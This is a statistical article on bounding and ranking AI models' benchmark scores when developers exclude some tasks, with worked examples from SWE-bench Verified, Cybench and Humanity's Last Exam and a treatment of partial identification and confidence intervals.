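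The divided group is less uniform than this calculation suggests. A task that nine of the ten systems solved is much more predictable than one that five solved. Leading systems also mostly solve the same divided tasks, so their results on these tasks aren't random. Liu and colleagues compared pairs of systems that each solved at least 370 tasks. The stronger system had solved a median of 93.5% of the tasks the weaker one solved, compared with 77.4% if their successes had been unrelated.

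For example, suppose one system solves 385 tasks and a slightly weaker one solves 375. With an overlap of 93.5%, the weaker system solves about 91% of the tasks the stronger one solved and 21% of those the stronger one failed. Without the stronger system's results, the best estimate of the weaker system's chance of solving any given task would be 75%. Results from even one comparable system therefore help considerably in predicting which excluded tasks GPT-5 would pass.

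The comparison is unreliable if the model is much stronger than the systems in the group. Claude Opus 5 failed 15 tasks in Vals AI's tests, so it solved at least 36 of the 51 tasks that none of the top ten systems solved. It is a newer model and may have seen some solutions in training. Whatever the reason, treating those 51 tasks as near-certain failures would have been wrong.

### Human difficulty labels

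If results on the individual tasks aren't available, human estimates of difficulty are the next best evidence. When OpenAI and its partners built SWE-bench Verified, three software developers reviewed each task and estimated how long a developer would need to work out and write the fix. OpenAI counts 196 tasks that should take less than 15 minutes and 45 that should take more than an hour, which leaves 259 in between. Vals AI counts 194 in the shortest class and 261 in the next, a difference too small to matter here.

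OpenAI has published the labels for every task, so anyone can look up its 23 exclusions. An advantage of the labels is that an unreliable testing environment can't affect them, because the developers were asked to assume that there was nothing wrong with the task. Vals AI supplies the other half of what the calculation needs, the pass rates in each class:

| Estimated time for a developer | Tasks | GPT-5 pass rate | Claude Opus 5 pass rate |
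|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 84% | 98% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 65% | 97% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 26% | 90% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 33% | 100% |

GPT-5's pass rate was lower in Vals AI's tests than in OpenAI's, so combining Vals AI's rates directly with the reported 74.9% would be wrong. Vals AI's rates can still give an estimate of the gap in pass rate between the excluded and reported tasks, if tasks in the same class are alike.

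Suppose 4 of the 23 excluded tasks would take less than 15 minutes, 12 between 15 minutes and an hour, and 7 more than an hour. GPT-5 solved 163, 170 and 12 tasks in those classes, after merging the two longest. Its expected number of passes on the 23 tasks is

4 × 163/194 + 12 × 170/261 + 7 × 12/45 = 13.0

or 56.7%. It solved 345 of the 500 tasks in total, which leaves 332 passes on the other 477, or 69.6%. The gap is −12.9 points. If the gap was the same in OpenAI's tests, *q* is 62.0% and the full-benchmark score is 74.3%.

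The next table repeats the calculation for other mixes. All are invented except the middle one, which roughly matches the full benchmark.

| Excluded tasks under 15 min / 15 min to 1 h / over 1 h | Expected passes, using Vals AI's rates | Gap (points) | GPT-5's full-benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 / 0 / 0 | 19.3 | +15.7 | 75.6% |
| 15 / 7 / 1 | 17.4 | +7.1 | 75.2% |
| 9 / 12 / 2 | 15.9 | +0.2 | 74.9% |
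| 4 / 12 / 7 | 13.0 | −12.9 | 74.3% |
| 0 / 0 / 23 | 6.1 | −44.4 | 72.9% |

Even the two extreme mixes give a range of 72.9% to 75.6%, which is narrower than the worst-case bounds of 71.5% to 76.1%. Someone who accepts that tasks in the same class are alike can therefore rule out the ends of the worst-case interval without looking up any labels.

The pass rates seem fairly stable across scaffolds. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Benchmark*, an earlier edition of its tests, used a scaffold with more tools. GPT-5 scored 68.8% overall and 83.5% on the tasks estimated to take under 15 minutes, both within a point of the later figures. But GPT-5 scored higher with OpenAI's scaffold than in either edition, and the extra passes may not be evenly spread across the classes.

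The labels are rough. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes a small test by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which engineers fixed six of the tasks. The four tasks labelled as taking under 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Six tasks are too few to judge the labels overall, and the engineers may not have known the projects well. The order of the classes looks sound, since the human fix changed an average of 5 lines of code in the quickest class, 14 in the next and 50 in the one-to-four-hour class.

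The labels also partly match what AI systems can do. Of the 285 tasks that all of the top ten systems solved, 49% had the under-15-minutes label, compared with 14% (about seven) of the 51 that none solved. Some of the tasks that no system solves may be flawed. Of 85 tasks that none of the top five systems could solve at the time, Brand and Denain examined 40 by hand and judged 14 to be invalid. They were deliberately strict, so the true number may be lower.

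The labels make little difference to the expected scores of the strongest models of 2026. Claude Opus 5 passed at least 90% of the tasks in every class, so changing the mix of excluded tasks would barely affect its expected score.

### Predicting individual results statistically

Statistical prediction combines all the published results into an estimate for each task the model hasn't run. The usual method is item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It gives each system an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, β. In the simplest version, called the Rasch model, the probability that a system passes a task is

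1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − β)</sup>)

If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the probability that the model solves the task is 50%. If ability is two units higher, it is 88%, and if it is two units lower, it is 12%. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the published results.

Under the Rasch model, once the task difficulties are known, the estimate of a system's ability depends only on how many tasks it passed, not on which ones. The overall score in GPT-5's launch post is therefore enough to estimate its ability. One finds the ability at which the predicted pass rates on the 477 reported tasks average 74.9%, then estimates *q* by averaging the predicted pass rates on the 23 excluded tasks at that ability.

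Stanford's AIMS lab fitted a Rasch model to the results of 134 systems on all 500 tasks, 67,000 results in total. It hid a fifth of the results and predicted them from the rest, with an AUC of 0.941. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen pass has a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, made two harder kinds of prediction on the same benchmark. First, they hid all results for some tasks and estimated how hard those tasks were from the issue text, the project's code, the human fix and the tests. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.72 for a method that used only each system's average score. Estimating difficulty this way would be useful for an excluded task that nobody has managed to run. Second, they predicted the results of new combinations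 of model and scaffold by adding the model's estimated ability to the scaffold's. The AUC was 0.93, compared with 0.85 for a method that used only each task's average pass rate.

These figures are encouraging but overstate how well the method would estimate *q*. The 134 systems range from one that solved 2 tasks to two that solved 396, and it is easy to predict that a very weak system will fail where a strong one passes. AUC also measures only whether the predictions are in the right order, so it could be excellent even if every predicted probability were too high by a similar amount and the estimate of *q* were badly wrong. A better test is to hide 23 tasks at a time and compare the predicted number of passes with the actual number.

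AIMS also chose the results to hide at random, whereas OpenAI's exclusions are tasks that caused technical trouble. If the environment made other systems fail those tasks, the model will overestimate their difficulty and underestimate *q*. Some tasks also have no variation in results for the model to fit. In the data Liu and colleagues used, 32 of the 500 tasks had the same result for all 134 systems. The weakest system solved only two tasks, so at least 30 of those 32 are tasks that no system solved. The results show that these tasks are hard or broken, but not how hard they are.

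Item response theory can predict scores poorly when the data are less complete. In *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses*, Helm, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of predicting benchmark scores when each model had answered a different random selection of questions. On a group of 18 tests, with eight answers per test, item response theory missed the true score by an average of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 for simply using the score on the eight answers. The researchers attribute the poor result to the lack of questions that all the models had answered. SWE-bench Verified avoids this problem because nearly every system has attempted nearly every task, but many benchmarks don't publish such complete results.

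The main risk is that a new model differs from the ones used to fit the predictions. Ge and colleagues' method of adding abilities together can't predict results for a model that is missing from their data. GPT-5's reported score gives its overall ability, but doesn't show whether the same tasks are hard for it as for earlier models. For instance, if GPT-5 is unusually good at judging plots, it might pass most of the seven excluded Matplotlib tasks that older systems failed.

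The risk is moderate for GPT-5, because the leaderboard systems date from 2023 to 2025 and include its contemporaries. It is greater for a model released in 2026. Helm and colleagues guarded against a milder version of this risk by leaving out every model from the same developer when they tested a prediction, so the method couldn't rely on closely related models. They also caution that missing results aren't random in practice, because which tests a model is run on is related to its developer, release date and expected performance. A stricter check for a launch post is to fit the prediction method to systems released before a certain date, predict how later systems did on the 23 excluded tasks, and use the size of the errors to set δ.

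## Deciding whether one model outranks another

When either model's results omit some tasks, one model is certain to lead on the full benchmark only if it would still lead with the least favourable results on the missing tasks. This is easiest to check using numbers of tasks instead of percentages.

### The decision rule

Let *P*<sub>A</sub> be the number of tasks that model A passed among those its developer counted, which is *ns*, and let *m*<sub>A</sub> be the number of tasks its developer excluded. *P*<sub>B</sub> and *m*<sub>B</sub> are the same numbers for model B. On the full benchmark, A would pass at least *P*<sub>A</sub> tasks and at most *P*<sub>A</sub> + *m*<sub>A</sub>. (These numbers can be fractions if a developer averaged several runs.)

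The worst case for A is that it would fail all its excluded tasks and B would pass all of its own. A would then have *P*<sub>A</sub> passes and B would have *P*<sub>B</sub> + *m*<sub>B</sub>. A therefore outranks B for certain only if

*P*<sub>A</sub> − *P*<sub>B</sub> > *m*<sub>B</sub>

A's lead in known passes must be larger than the number of results missing for B. A's missing results don't appear on the right-hand side because *P*<sub>A</sub> already counts them as failures.

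The best case for A reverses these results, so its lead on the full benchmark lies between

(*P*<sub>A</sub> − *P*<sub>B</sub> − *m*<sub>B</sub>)/*N* and (*P*<sub>A</sub> − *P*<sub>B</sub> + *m*<sub>A</sub>)/*N*

The width of this range is (*m*<sub>A</sub> + *m*<sub>B</sub>)/*N*. The table applies the rule to the three situations that occur in practice.

| Excluded tasks | A is certainly ahead if | B is certainly ahead if | Width of the range for the lead |
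|---|---|---|---|
| Only A has them (*m* tasks) | *P*<sub>A</sub> > *P*<sub>B</sub> | *P*<sub>B</sub> − *P*<sub>A</sub> > *m* | *m*/*N* |
| Both exclude the same *m* tasks | *P*<sub>A</sub> − *P*<sub>B</sub> > *m* | *P*<sub>B</sub> − *P*<sub>A</sub> > *m* | 2*m*/*N* |
| Each excludes different tasks | *P*<sub>A</sub> − *P*<sub>B</sub> > *m*<sub>B</sub> | *P*<sub>B</sub> − *P*<sub>A</sub> > *m*<sub>A</sub> | (*m*<sub>A</sub> + *m*<sub>B</sub>)/*N* |

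When both scores cover the same 477 of 500 tasks, the range for one model's lead over the other on the full benchmark is 9.2 points wide, twice the 4.6 points for a single score. Either model could pass all 23 missing tasks while the other passes none, even though neither gained from the choice of tasks in the published scores.

### GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1

GPT-5 passed an average of 357.3 tasks out of 477, and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 372.5 out of 500. Claude Opus 4.1 has 15.2 more known passes, but GPT-5 has 23 missing results, so either model could rank higher. On the full benchmark, GPT-5 could be anywhere from 3.0 percentage points behind to 1.6 percentage points ahead.

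The break-even pass rate is the value of *q* at which the two full-benchmark scores are equal. If only A has excluded tasks, it is

break-even *q* = (*P*<sub>B</sub> − *P*<sub>A</sub>)/*m*

GPT-5's break-even rate is 15.2/23, or about 66%, so in a single run it would need to pass at least 16 of the 23 excluded tasks to lead. Rounding in the published scores could put the break-even rate between 64% and 68%. Sixteen passes would be enough anywhere in that range, and 15 might be enough near the low end.

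A break-even rate below 0% or above 100% settles the order, because no possible result on the excluded tasks could reverse it. OpenAI's older model o3 scored 69.1% on the same 477 tasks, and its break-even rate against Claude Opus 4.1 is 186%. Claude Opus 4.1 is therefore ahead by between 4.0 and 8.6 points.

The break-even rate shows which assumptions about *q* settle the order of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 leads if the excluded tasks are no harder for it than the others (*q* ≥ *s*). It also leads if *q* is less than 8.7 points from *s*, or if the odds of passing differ by a factor of no more than 1.5. Both limits are strict for a group of 23 tasks. The order remains open under the looser limits discussed earlier, such as 20 points or a factor of 2, and under the assumption that the excluded tasks are no easier (*q* ≤ *s*).

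I would put the odds slightly in GPT-5's favour, if the excluded tasks are ordinary ones.

If it had a 74.9% chance of passing each task that couldn't run on OpenAI's machines, it would pass at least 16 of them about four times in five. But if whatever stopped those tasks from running also makes them harder, lowering that chance by about nine percentage points, Claude Opus 4.1 leads.

The published scores don't show which model did better on the 477 tasks that both attempted. Anthropic gave only an overall score for Claude Opus 4.1, which includes its results on the 23 tasks that OpenAI left out. If Claude Opus 4.1 passed all 23, it passed 349.5 of the other 477 (73.3%), fewer than GPT-5 did. If it passed none of the 23, it passed 372.5 of the 477 (78.1%), more than GPT-5 did. The two models tie on the shared tasks if Claude Opus 4.1 passed 15.2 of the 23, which is also how many GPT-5 would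 need to pass to tie on the full benchmark. Anthropic could settle the comparison on the shared tasks by publishing a result for each task, without a rerun of GPT-5.

### Models with the same exclusions

OpenAI reported scores for GPT-5 and several of its other models in the same table, excluding the same 23 tasks for each. GPT-5 led o3 by 5.8 points, or 27.7 of the 477 tasks. Because this lead is larger than 23 tasks, GPT-5 would still be almost five tasks ahead if it failed every excluded task and o3 passed them all. Its lead on the full benchmark is between 0.9 and 10.1 points.

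This verdict covers only the missing tasks, not the effect of GPT-5's special prompt, which OpenAI reported did not benefit o3.

GPT-5 mini scored 71.0%, which is 3.9 points or 18.6 tasks behind GPT-5. That gap is smaller than the 23 excluded tasks, so the published scores alone can't prove which model ranks higher. On the full benchmark, GPT-5 could be anywhere from 0.9 points behind to 8.3 points ahead. To overtake it, GPT-5 mini would have to pass at least 19 more of the excluded tasks than GPT-5, for example by passing all 23 while GPT-5 passed four. Hardly anyone would expect that from a smaller version of the same model, so a very weak assumption about the excluded tasks is enough to rank GPT-5 higher.

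One such assumption is that both models would pass the same share of the excluded tasks. The excluded tasks then add the same amount to both scores and cancel out:

A's lead on the full benchmark = (*n*/*N*)(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)

If the excluded tasks are equally hard for both models, GPT-5 still ranks above GPT-5 mini, but its lead shrinks from 3.9 points to 3.7. The result holds even if the excluded tasks are much harder than the others, so it doesn't require assuming that tasks are missing at random.

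The pass rates don't have to be exactly equal either. The order holds unless the trailing model's pass rate on the excluded tasks is higher than the leader's by at least

(*n*/*m*)(*s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>)

For a 477-task subset, *n*/*m* is 20.7, so offsetting each point of a reported lead takes a 20.7-point advantage on the excluded tasks. To match GPT-5 on the full benchmark, GPT-5 mini would need to score 81 points higher than GPT-5 on those tasks. o3 would need to score 120 points higher, which is impossible because scores can differ by at most 100 points.

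The excluded tasks can still reverse a small lead. GPT-5 nano, the smallest of the three GPT-5 models, scored 54.7%, just ahead of GPT-4.1's 54.6%. GPT-4.1 would lead on the full benchmark if it passed one more of the excluded tasks than GPT-5 nano.

A tie on the reported tasks, like a lead, may not hold on the full benchmark. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each solved 22 of 39 challenges in the Cybench hacking tests. The full benchmark has 40, so the missing challenge could put either model ahead by 2.5 percentage points.

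### Models with different exclusions

If two developers exclude different tasks, the worst-case rule stays the same, but assuming equal pass rates becomes less useful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is missing results for 11 tasks and GPT-4.1 for 23, so the possible difference between their full-benchmark scores spans a range of 34 tasks, or 6.8 percentage points.

Assuming that both models do equally well can remove uncertainty only about tasks missing from both scores. If all 11 of Anthropic's missing tasks were among OpenAI's 23, 12 tasks would remain uncertain, or 2.4 points. If the two lists had no tasks in common, the assumption would have no effect. Epoch AI gives the number of tasks that Anthropic excluded but not their names, so readers can't tell from its notes how many tasks the two lists share.

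On Cybench, Anthropic reported a score of 90% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 37 of the 40 challenges, or 33.3 passes, and 82% for Claude Opus 4.5 on 39, or 32.0 passes. The comparison is close, but Claude Opus 4.5 could gain at most one pass from its missing result, which is less than the 1.3-pass gap, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 appears certain to be ahead.

But Anthropic rounded both scores to whole percentages. If Claude Sonnet 4.6's unrounded score was just above 89.5% and Claude Opus 4.5's was just below 82.5%, the lead would be slightly less than one pass. The printed scores therefore settle the order, but some of the unrounded scores consistent with them do not. When a lead exceeds the threshold by only a fraction of a task, it is worth repeating the calculation with the least favourable rounding.

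Anthropic later compared the two models more fairly, by scoring both on the same 35 challenges. According to *Cybench*, a third-party summary of the results in the Claude Mythos Preview system card, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89%. This comparison is less conclusive about the full benchmark, however, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads by only about 2.5 passes and five challenges are missing. On the full benchmark, it could be anywhere from 6.4 percentage points behind to 18.6 points ahead.

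### A large exclusion that left an order settled

A model can go untested on a large part of a benchmark and still be certain to lead. For example, in early 2025 the best models correctly answered only a small share of the 2,500 difficult academic questions in Humanity's Last Exam. About 14% of the questions (roughly 350) require the model to look at an image. In *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested eight models, two of which could not process images. They tested those two on only the text questions and marked their scores with an asterisk.

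OpenAI's o3-mini, tested only on the benchmark's 2,150 text questions, scored 13.4% at its high reasoning setting, or about 288 correct answers. OpenAI's o1, which can process images, scored 8.0% on all 2,500 questions, or 200 correct answers. If o3-mini got all 350 image questions wrong, it would still be about 88 correct answers ahead, with a full-benchmark score of 11.5%. If it got them all right, it would score 25.5%. Its lead over o1 is therefore between 3.5 and 17.5 points.

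The excluded share was three times as large as in GPT-5's case, but only the leading model had missing results. Those missing results make the size of its lead very uncertain, though it still clearly ranks higher.

The other text-only model, DeepSeek-R1, also scored a higher percentage than o1, 8.5% against 8.0%. But 8.5% of 2,150 questions is about 183 correct answers, 17 fewer than o1. DeepSeek-R1 would need to answer at least 18 of the 350 image questions correctly, or about 5%, to overtake o1.

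DeepSeek-R1's score excludes the image questions because the model can't see images, and under the target chosen earlier, a task that a model can't do counts as a failure. If it got all the image questions wrong, its score would be 7.3%, and o1 would lead. Guessing might change the order. Phan and colleagues report that 24% of the questions are multiple choice, with at least five options each. If that share also applies to the image questions, random guessing would get up to 4.8% of them right, which is almost exactly the break-even rate.

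DeepSeek-R1 outscored o1 on the text-only questions, where o1 scored 7.8%, but this doesn't prove that it beats o1 on the full exam. Phan and colleagues also warn that small changes in scores close to zero are not strong evidence of progress.

Whether published scores settle a ranking depends partly on which model has missing results. On the same questions, o3-mini led DeepSeek-R1, the other text-only model, by 4.9 points, or about 105 questions. Its lead over o1 in the published scores was only slightly larger, at 5.4 points. But DeepSeek-R1 has 350 missing results and o1 has none, so the published scores establish only o3-mini's lead over o1. If neither text-only model can answer the image questions, o3-mini also leads DeepSeek-R1.

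### Comparing Cybench scores from two developers

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 gives comparison with other models as one reason for using Cybench. For a fair comparison, another model's score would need to cover all 40 challenges and use the same metric. The score in xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) appears to meet the first condition, because the card describes Cybench as a collection of 40 challenges and mentions no exclusions. It reports a success rate of 0.43 for Grok 4 when unguided, that is, without hints about the steps of each challenge.

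Claude Opus 4's full-benchmark score is between 55.0% and 57.5%, at least 12 points above Grok 4's, but the two scores are not comparable. Anthropic counted a challenge as solved if Claude Opus 4 succeeded at least once in 30 attempts, whereas xAI reported a success rate and did not mention repeated attempts.

Claude Opus 4 might have solved each of its 22 challenges only once in 30 attempts, or every time. Allowing for the missing challenge, its success rate per attempt could be anywhere from 1.8% to 57.5%. Grok 4's 43% lies inside that range, so we can't tell from the published results which model was better at solving the challenges in a single attempt.

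Later scores are easier to compare. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives a success rate of 53%, and the lower bound calculated earlier for Claude Opus 4.6's success rate per attempt is 86.0%. If xAI's figure is also a success rate per attempt on all 40 challenges, Claude Opus 4.6 ranks higher regardless of its results on the missing challenges. xAI concluded that Grok 4.20 "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities" on Cybench.

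The Grok 4.20 card doesn't restate the number of challenges, but the check for impossible percentages gives some support for 40. In single runs, 17 passes out of 40 is 0.425 and 21 out of 40 is 0.525, which round to 0.43 and 0.53 if halves round up. No denominator from 35 to 39 can produce both figures.

The ranking also doesn't depend on the exact number of challenges left out. If xAI had left out five without disclosing it, Grok 4.20's highest possible score would be 58.9%, still far below 86.0%. xAI would have had to leave out at least 29 of the 40 to put the order in doubt. This calculation is useful whenever a developer doesn't disclose *n*, because a large lead may hold for any plausible number of exclusions.

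### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models pass nearly every task. Leads at the top then become so small that a few missing results can reverse them. In Vals AI's ranking for SWE-bench Verified, as of 1 September 2026, the top three scores were:

| Model | Score | Tasks passed out of 500 | Tasks behind the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% | 485 | 0 |
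| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 96.4% | 482 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.2% | 481 | 4 |

All three scores cover the full benchmark and come from the same scaffold, so missing tasks create no uncertainty about the models' order, although chance might create some. If Vals AI had been unable to run three of the tasks that Claude Opus 5 passed, it would have had 482 known passes, the same as DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the order would have been uncertain.

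Saturation can also make it impossible to prove a lead. A model that passes every task in the reported subset is guaranteed a full-benchmark score of only *n*/*N*. If a rival has scored at least that high on the full benchmark, no result on the subset can prove that the new model is ahead. For OpenAI's 477 tasks, the guaranteed score is 95.4%. Six entries in Vals AI's ranking had reached it, so a developer that used OpenAI's exclusion list could report 100% and still not prove a lead over any of them. For Epoch AI's 484 tasks, the guaranteed score is 96.8%, which only Claude Opus 5 had passed.

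If two models leave out the same 23 tasks and one passes every reported task, it is certain to rank higher on the full benchmark only if the other scored below about 95.2% on the reported tasks. Above that, the other model failed at most 23 reported tasks, so the missing results could erase the lead.

*Cybench* lists both Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview at 100% on 35 of the benchmark's 40 challenges. The five missing challenges could put either model ahead by as much as 12.5 points on the full benchmark. A developer that wants to distinguish its strongest models would learn more from running those five than from rerunning the other 35.

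### Ranking several models

The same rule can be used to rank any number of models. Each model gets a lowest and a highest possible full-benchmark score, and one model is certainly ahead of another if its lowest score is above the other's highest. Among *M* models,

best possible rank = 1 + the number of models certainly ahead

worst possible rank = *M* − the number of models certainly behind

Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, use this kind of counting when the uncertainty comes from random variation rather than missing tasks. They test whether each pair of models differs by more than random variation would explain, then count how many models are significantly better or worse than a given model. Because many tests produce some false alarms, they apply a stricter standard as the number of models grows. Worst-case bounds need no such correction, since any order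 they settle between two models holds for every possible result on the missing tasks.

The next table applies the counting rule to Claude Opus 4.1 and the seven models that have a SWE-bench Verified score in OpenAI's GPT-5 table. The entry for an eighth model is blank.

| Model | Reported score | Possible full-benchmark score | Possible rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.9% | 71.5% to 76.1% | 1 to 3 |
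| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | 74.5% | 1 or 2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71.0% | 67.7% to 72.3% | 2 to 5 |
| o3 | 69.1% | 65.9% to 70.5% | 3 to 5 |
| o4-mini | 68.1% | 65.0% to 69.6% | 3 to 5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 54.7% | 52.2% to 56.8% | 6 or 7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.6% | 52.1% to 56.7% | 6 or 7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23.6% | 22.5% to 27.1% | 8 |

Claude Opus 4.1 has a narrower range of possible ranks than GPT-5, even though its reported score is lower. Its score covers every task, and only GPT-5 could be ahead of it, so it ranks first or second. GPT-5 could fall to third if it did very badly on the excluded tasks and GPT-5 mini did very well.

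The published scores determine which model ranks higher in 22 of the 28 possible pairs. The other six are undecided, so the ranking is a partial order. GPT-5 mini might be ahead of GPT-5, and o3 might be ahead of GPT-5 mini, but o3 can't be ahead of GPT-5. This is consistent because the first two possibilities require opposite results for GPT-5 mini on the excluded tasks, so they can't both be true.

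A list of possible ranks contains less information than a list of the pairs whose order is settled. For example, the ranks show that GPT-5 and o3 could each be third, but not that GPT-5 is always ahead of o3. Anyone who publishes a range of ranks should also state which pairs are settled.

If we assume that an OpenAI model that did better than another on the 477 reported tasks would also pass at least as many of the 23 excluded ones, then the seven OpenAI models keep their published order, and only the order of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 remains undecided. This assumption is easy to accept for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, which are 18.6 tasks apart, but much less convincing for GPT-5 nano and GPT-4.1, which are half a task apart.

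The range of possible ranks is wider when more rivals have similar scores. Suppose a developer tested a new model with Vals AI's scaffold but left out 23 tasks, and compared it with the 88 entries in Vals AI's ranking. A reported score of 97% would put the model anywhere from 1st to 10th. A score of 74.9% would put it anywhere from 43rd to 57th, because many models have scores in the mid-seventies. The interval for the full-benchmark score is 4.6 points wide in both cases.

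Partial scores may be enough to support a weaker claim about rank even when they can't support a stronger one. OpenAI could not establish from the published scores that GPT-5 ranked first among these eight models, but it could have claimed a place in the top three without assuming anything about the 23 missing tasks.

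## Adding sampling error and run-to-run variation

The bounds so far treat each published pass rate as exact, but the rate depends partly on chance variation between runs and in the choice of tasks.

### Fixed tasks and sampled tasks

Suppose model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52, and each gives the same answers every time it is run. B is certainly better on these 100 questions. But we have little reason to think B would also score higher on 100 new ones, because the score of a model with an even chance on each question typically differs from 50 by about five. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives this example and separates the variation between repeated answers from the variation due to the choice of questions.

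Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, puts the two in one formula. He imagines that the tasks are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of tasks. If a developer averages *K* runs on *n* tasks, the variance of the score (the square of its standard error) is

(variance between tasks + average run-to-run variance / *K*) / *n*

The variance between tasks comes from some tasks being harder than others, and it can be ignored if the claim is only about these 500 tasks.

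Wang thinks people rarely care about claims limited to a fixed set of questions, and gives a driving test with published questions as an exception. Wang is probably right about people choosing a model, but not about people checking a published ranking.

The 500 tasks come from twelve Python projects and are not a random sample of all programming work, so the sampling calculation applies at best to other tasks that the same people might have collected in the same way.

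### A confidence interval around the bounds

Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, showed how to combine sampling error with missing data. Their main example is an average with some outcomes missing, which is the benchmark problem. The calculation has four steps:

1. Find the standard error of the reported score, √[*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*]. For GPT-5 this is 2.0 points.
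2. Multiply it by *n*/*N* to get the standard error of each bound, which is 1.9 points.
3. Divide the width of the identification interval, *m*/*N*, by that standard error. Call the result *r*. For GPT-5 it is 4.6/1.9, or about 2.4.
4. Find the critical value *C* for which Φ(*C* + *r*) − Φ(−*C*) = 0.95, where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution below *x*. Then move each bound outward by *C* standard errors.

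*C* is 1.96 when no tasks are missing. It falls to 1.77 when *r* is 0.5, 1.68 when *r* is 1 and 1.65 when *r* is 2. For GPT-5, *C* is 1.645, so each bound moves outward by 3.1 points. This widens the range from 71.5%–76.1% to 68.3%–79.2%.

The critical value falls because the true score can't be close to both ends of a wide interval. Suppose GPT-5 would fail every excluded task, so its true score equals the lower bound. If GPT-5 was lucky enough on the reported tasks, the whole confidence interval is too high and misses the true score. Bad luck could also cause a miss, but it would have to lower both bounds by more than the 4.6 points between them plus the usual margin. Nearly all the risk is therefore on one side, and a critical value of 1.645 leaves 5% on that side. With no missing tasks, the risk is the same on both sides, and 1.96 leaves 2.5% on each.

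If someone repeated the whole exercise many times with new tasks, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score, or more if the true score is well inside the bounds. Earlier methods, including one by Horowitz and Manski, aimed to cover the entire identification interval, which requires a critical value of 1.96 at both ends and gives GPT-5 a range of 67.7% to 79.8%. Someone who wants to know GPT-5's score doesn't need to cover the entire interval.

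Using 1.645 every time would be simpler, but when only a few tasks are missing, it would make the interval narrower than if none were missing. A model that scores 74.9% on all 500 tasks has an ordinary confidence interval 7.6 points wide. With one task missing and a critical value of 1.645, the interval would be 6.6 points wide. The formula in step 4 gives a critical value of 1.91 and a width of 7.6 points.

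The four steps assume that 4.6% of tasks would always be missing, but another 500 tasks would probably not include exactly 23 that fail on OpenAI's machines. Imbens and Manski also give a method for this case, in which the width is itself an estimate. Their method barely changes GPT-5's range, which becomes 68.1% to 79.2%, but the proof behind the method had a gap.

Stoye (2007), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that the proof depends on a condition nobody had noticed. As the true width approaches zero, the estimate of the width has to become exact much faster than estimates normally do, a property called superefficiency. A count of missing tasks has this property because the count is zero in every sample if tasks never go missing. Stoye confirmed that the interval is valid for averages with missing data, so GPT-5's range remains valid.

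His correction matters when the two ends of the range come from separate estimates, which can happen if an analyst uses other systems' results to set limits on *q*. Stoye proposed a different interval for such cases, with critical values chosen by treating a very small estimated width as zero. This interval can also be empty if the estimated upper bound is far below the estimated lower bound, which is again a sign of conflicting assumptions.

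The standard error in step 1 can be too small because related tasks tend to succeed or fail together. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this, and found that they were about three times as large as ordinary ones on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage. SWE-bench Verified's tasks are not independent either, since 231 of the 500 come from Django, but its twelve projects are too few for a reliable correction.

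The other is a perfect score, such as Claude Mythos Preview's on the 35 Cybench challenges that Anthropic reported. The formula gives a standard error of zero, which can't be right for a sample of 35. An exact calculation shows that a model with a true pass rate of 91.8% would still solve all 35 one time in twenty. The lower limit for the full set of 40 is then about 80%, compared with a worst-case bound of 87.5%.

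### Run-to-run variation on the same tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much SWE-bench Verified scores vary between repeated runs of the same setup. The study ran three models with two scaffolds and two settings each, ten times per combination, on all 500 tasks. For each combination, the standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5, and the best and worst runs were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart.

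Half of these runs used a temperature of zero, a setting that should make a model always choose its most likely next word. The scores varied anyway, because of rounding and the way the hardware groups requests. In one case, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B on a Django task were identical for the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the first run, the model then set out to "search for" a piece of code, put its edit in the wrong place and failed. In the second, it set out to "check" the source, searched more widely and passed.

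No model in the study scored above about 64% on average, so the figures are only a rough guide to GPT-5. If its standard deviation was also 1.5 points, the method of Imbens and Manski gives these ranges for its score on the fixed set of 500 tasks:

| Runs averaged | 95% range for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 69.8% to 77.8% |
| 5 | 70.4% to 77.1% |
| 20 | 70.9% to 76.6% |
| 100 | 71.2% to 76.3% |
| No limit | 71.5% to 76.1% |

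The table starts at two runs because, as shown earlier, the published score can't come from one.

Chance also affects rankings described as settled in the previous section. GPT-5's worst-case lead over o3 was 0.9 points. For the 95% range for that lead to exclude zero, OpenAI would need about 14 runs of each model if the standard deviation were 1.5 points, or three if it were 0.7 points.

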